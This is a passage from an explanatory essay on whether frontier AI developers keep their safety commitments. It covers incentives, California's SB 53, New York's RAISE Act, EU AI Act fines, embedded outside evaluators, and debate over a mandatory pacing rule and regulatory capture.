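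The sceptic argues that a company that keeps expensive promises will lose to one that doesn't. A developer can reply that its framework may become law for everyone. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A company that writes an early framework can shape those rules and see its rivals bear similar costs. It might also persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary. Either way, the company gains from its own promise, so a developer who gives this reply accepts the sceptic's view of its motives.

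Most of the replies therefore describe pressures that raise the private return on keeping a promise, but the company's decision still depends on that return. If angry staff, bad press and lost influence would cost the company in the example more than $150 million a year, it would buy a safeguard it would otherwise refuse. These pressures are weakest when the delay would be long, a rival is close and the failure would be hard to see.

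### When breaking a promise is illegal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, turned some voluntary safety commitments into legal duties in January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

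New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators had first passed a stronger version, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated to weaken both provisions.

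The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still obey the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers and to restrict or recall a model.

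The maximum fines differ enormously. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would come to $67.2 billion over a full year. For a company of that size, the limits would be:

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
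| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days, or $2 billion |

Suppose the company in the example has $10 billion in yearly revenue. Skipping the safeguard saves it $150 million a year, so California would have to fine it for 150 violations a year, at $1 million each, to change its decision. The largest European fine would be $300 million, which would be enough if the company expected to pay it at least every other year. The American laws may still work because an incident report or a state lawsuit can damage a company's reputation, which can cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

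Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises apart from their legal duties. Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document that covers California's law and the EU code. According to that document, OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law and define catastrophe differently. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework's is thousands of deaths or injuries. The legal document therefore has to cover smaller disasters, but a court might not treat every promise in the voluntary one as binding.

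The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord covers companies whose own frameworks are weaker, but it carries no fines. A company that broke it would risk displeasing a government that also buys AI and controls chip exports, which could matter more than California's $1 million fine.

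### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with good access could catch failures that reputational pressure doesn't, such as the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's filters. Under its framework, Anthropic must get an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if its trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, while its executives, its board or the trust can each judge that the report leaves out too much. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

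In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond this requirement. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

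The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delay matters because a warning published after a model's release comes too late to prevent harm from its first weeks of use.

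AI evaluators have access because the companies agreed to let them in, whereas bank examiners work for the government and can't be sent away by the bank. Mills reports that some people distrust such evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to be lenient, although covering up a serious problem would risk the reputation that makes it useful.

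### Why some developers want rules that bind everyone

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed a slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

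A developer that voluntarily adopts the proposed wait can lose its lead, but a common rule can prevent this. Suppose a developer is 60 days ahead of its closest rival. If it alone waits 75 days, the rival ends up 15 days ahead. If both must wait 75 days when they reach the same point, both are delayed but the leader stays 60 days ahead. A company may therefore sincerely support a law requiring the wait and still decline to wait alone.

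A common rule would also be easier to rely on than a series of announcements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The pauses of August 2026 were neither predictable nor verifiable. Each company chose when to stop and restart, and the public learned of both pauses in training only after they had begun.

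David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge has some merit, because leading developers can afford rules that smaller ones cannot. Compliance that cost $100 million a year would take 0.15% of the income of a company with $67.2 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $1 billion. A compulsory wait could also protect the companies already in front, and Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give evaluators access.

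Amodei's plan would also constrain Anthropic, since the government could stop the company's own training. The plan applies to frontier developers, and Anthropic asks regulators in its framework to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. A rule that a company supports out of self-interest can still reduce harm to outsiders, just as a carmaker that supports strict brake standards to hurt a cheaper rival still makes the roads safer. The details of the rule matter more than the motive behind it. The rule will probably protect the leading companies if they write the tests and choose the testers, but the charge of regulatory capture becomes much weaker if an independent agency can fail a leading company's model and a newcomer can pass at a reasonable cost.

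Foreign competition is a harder problem for the plan. Mills reports that Trump has refused to slow AI down, writing that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" An American law would not bind developers in China, so American companies could still lose part of their lead during a 75-day wait. For this reason, Anthropic wants countries to coordinate their rules, but governments would then have to trust one another to enforce them.
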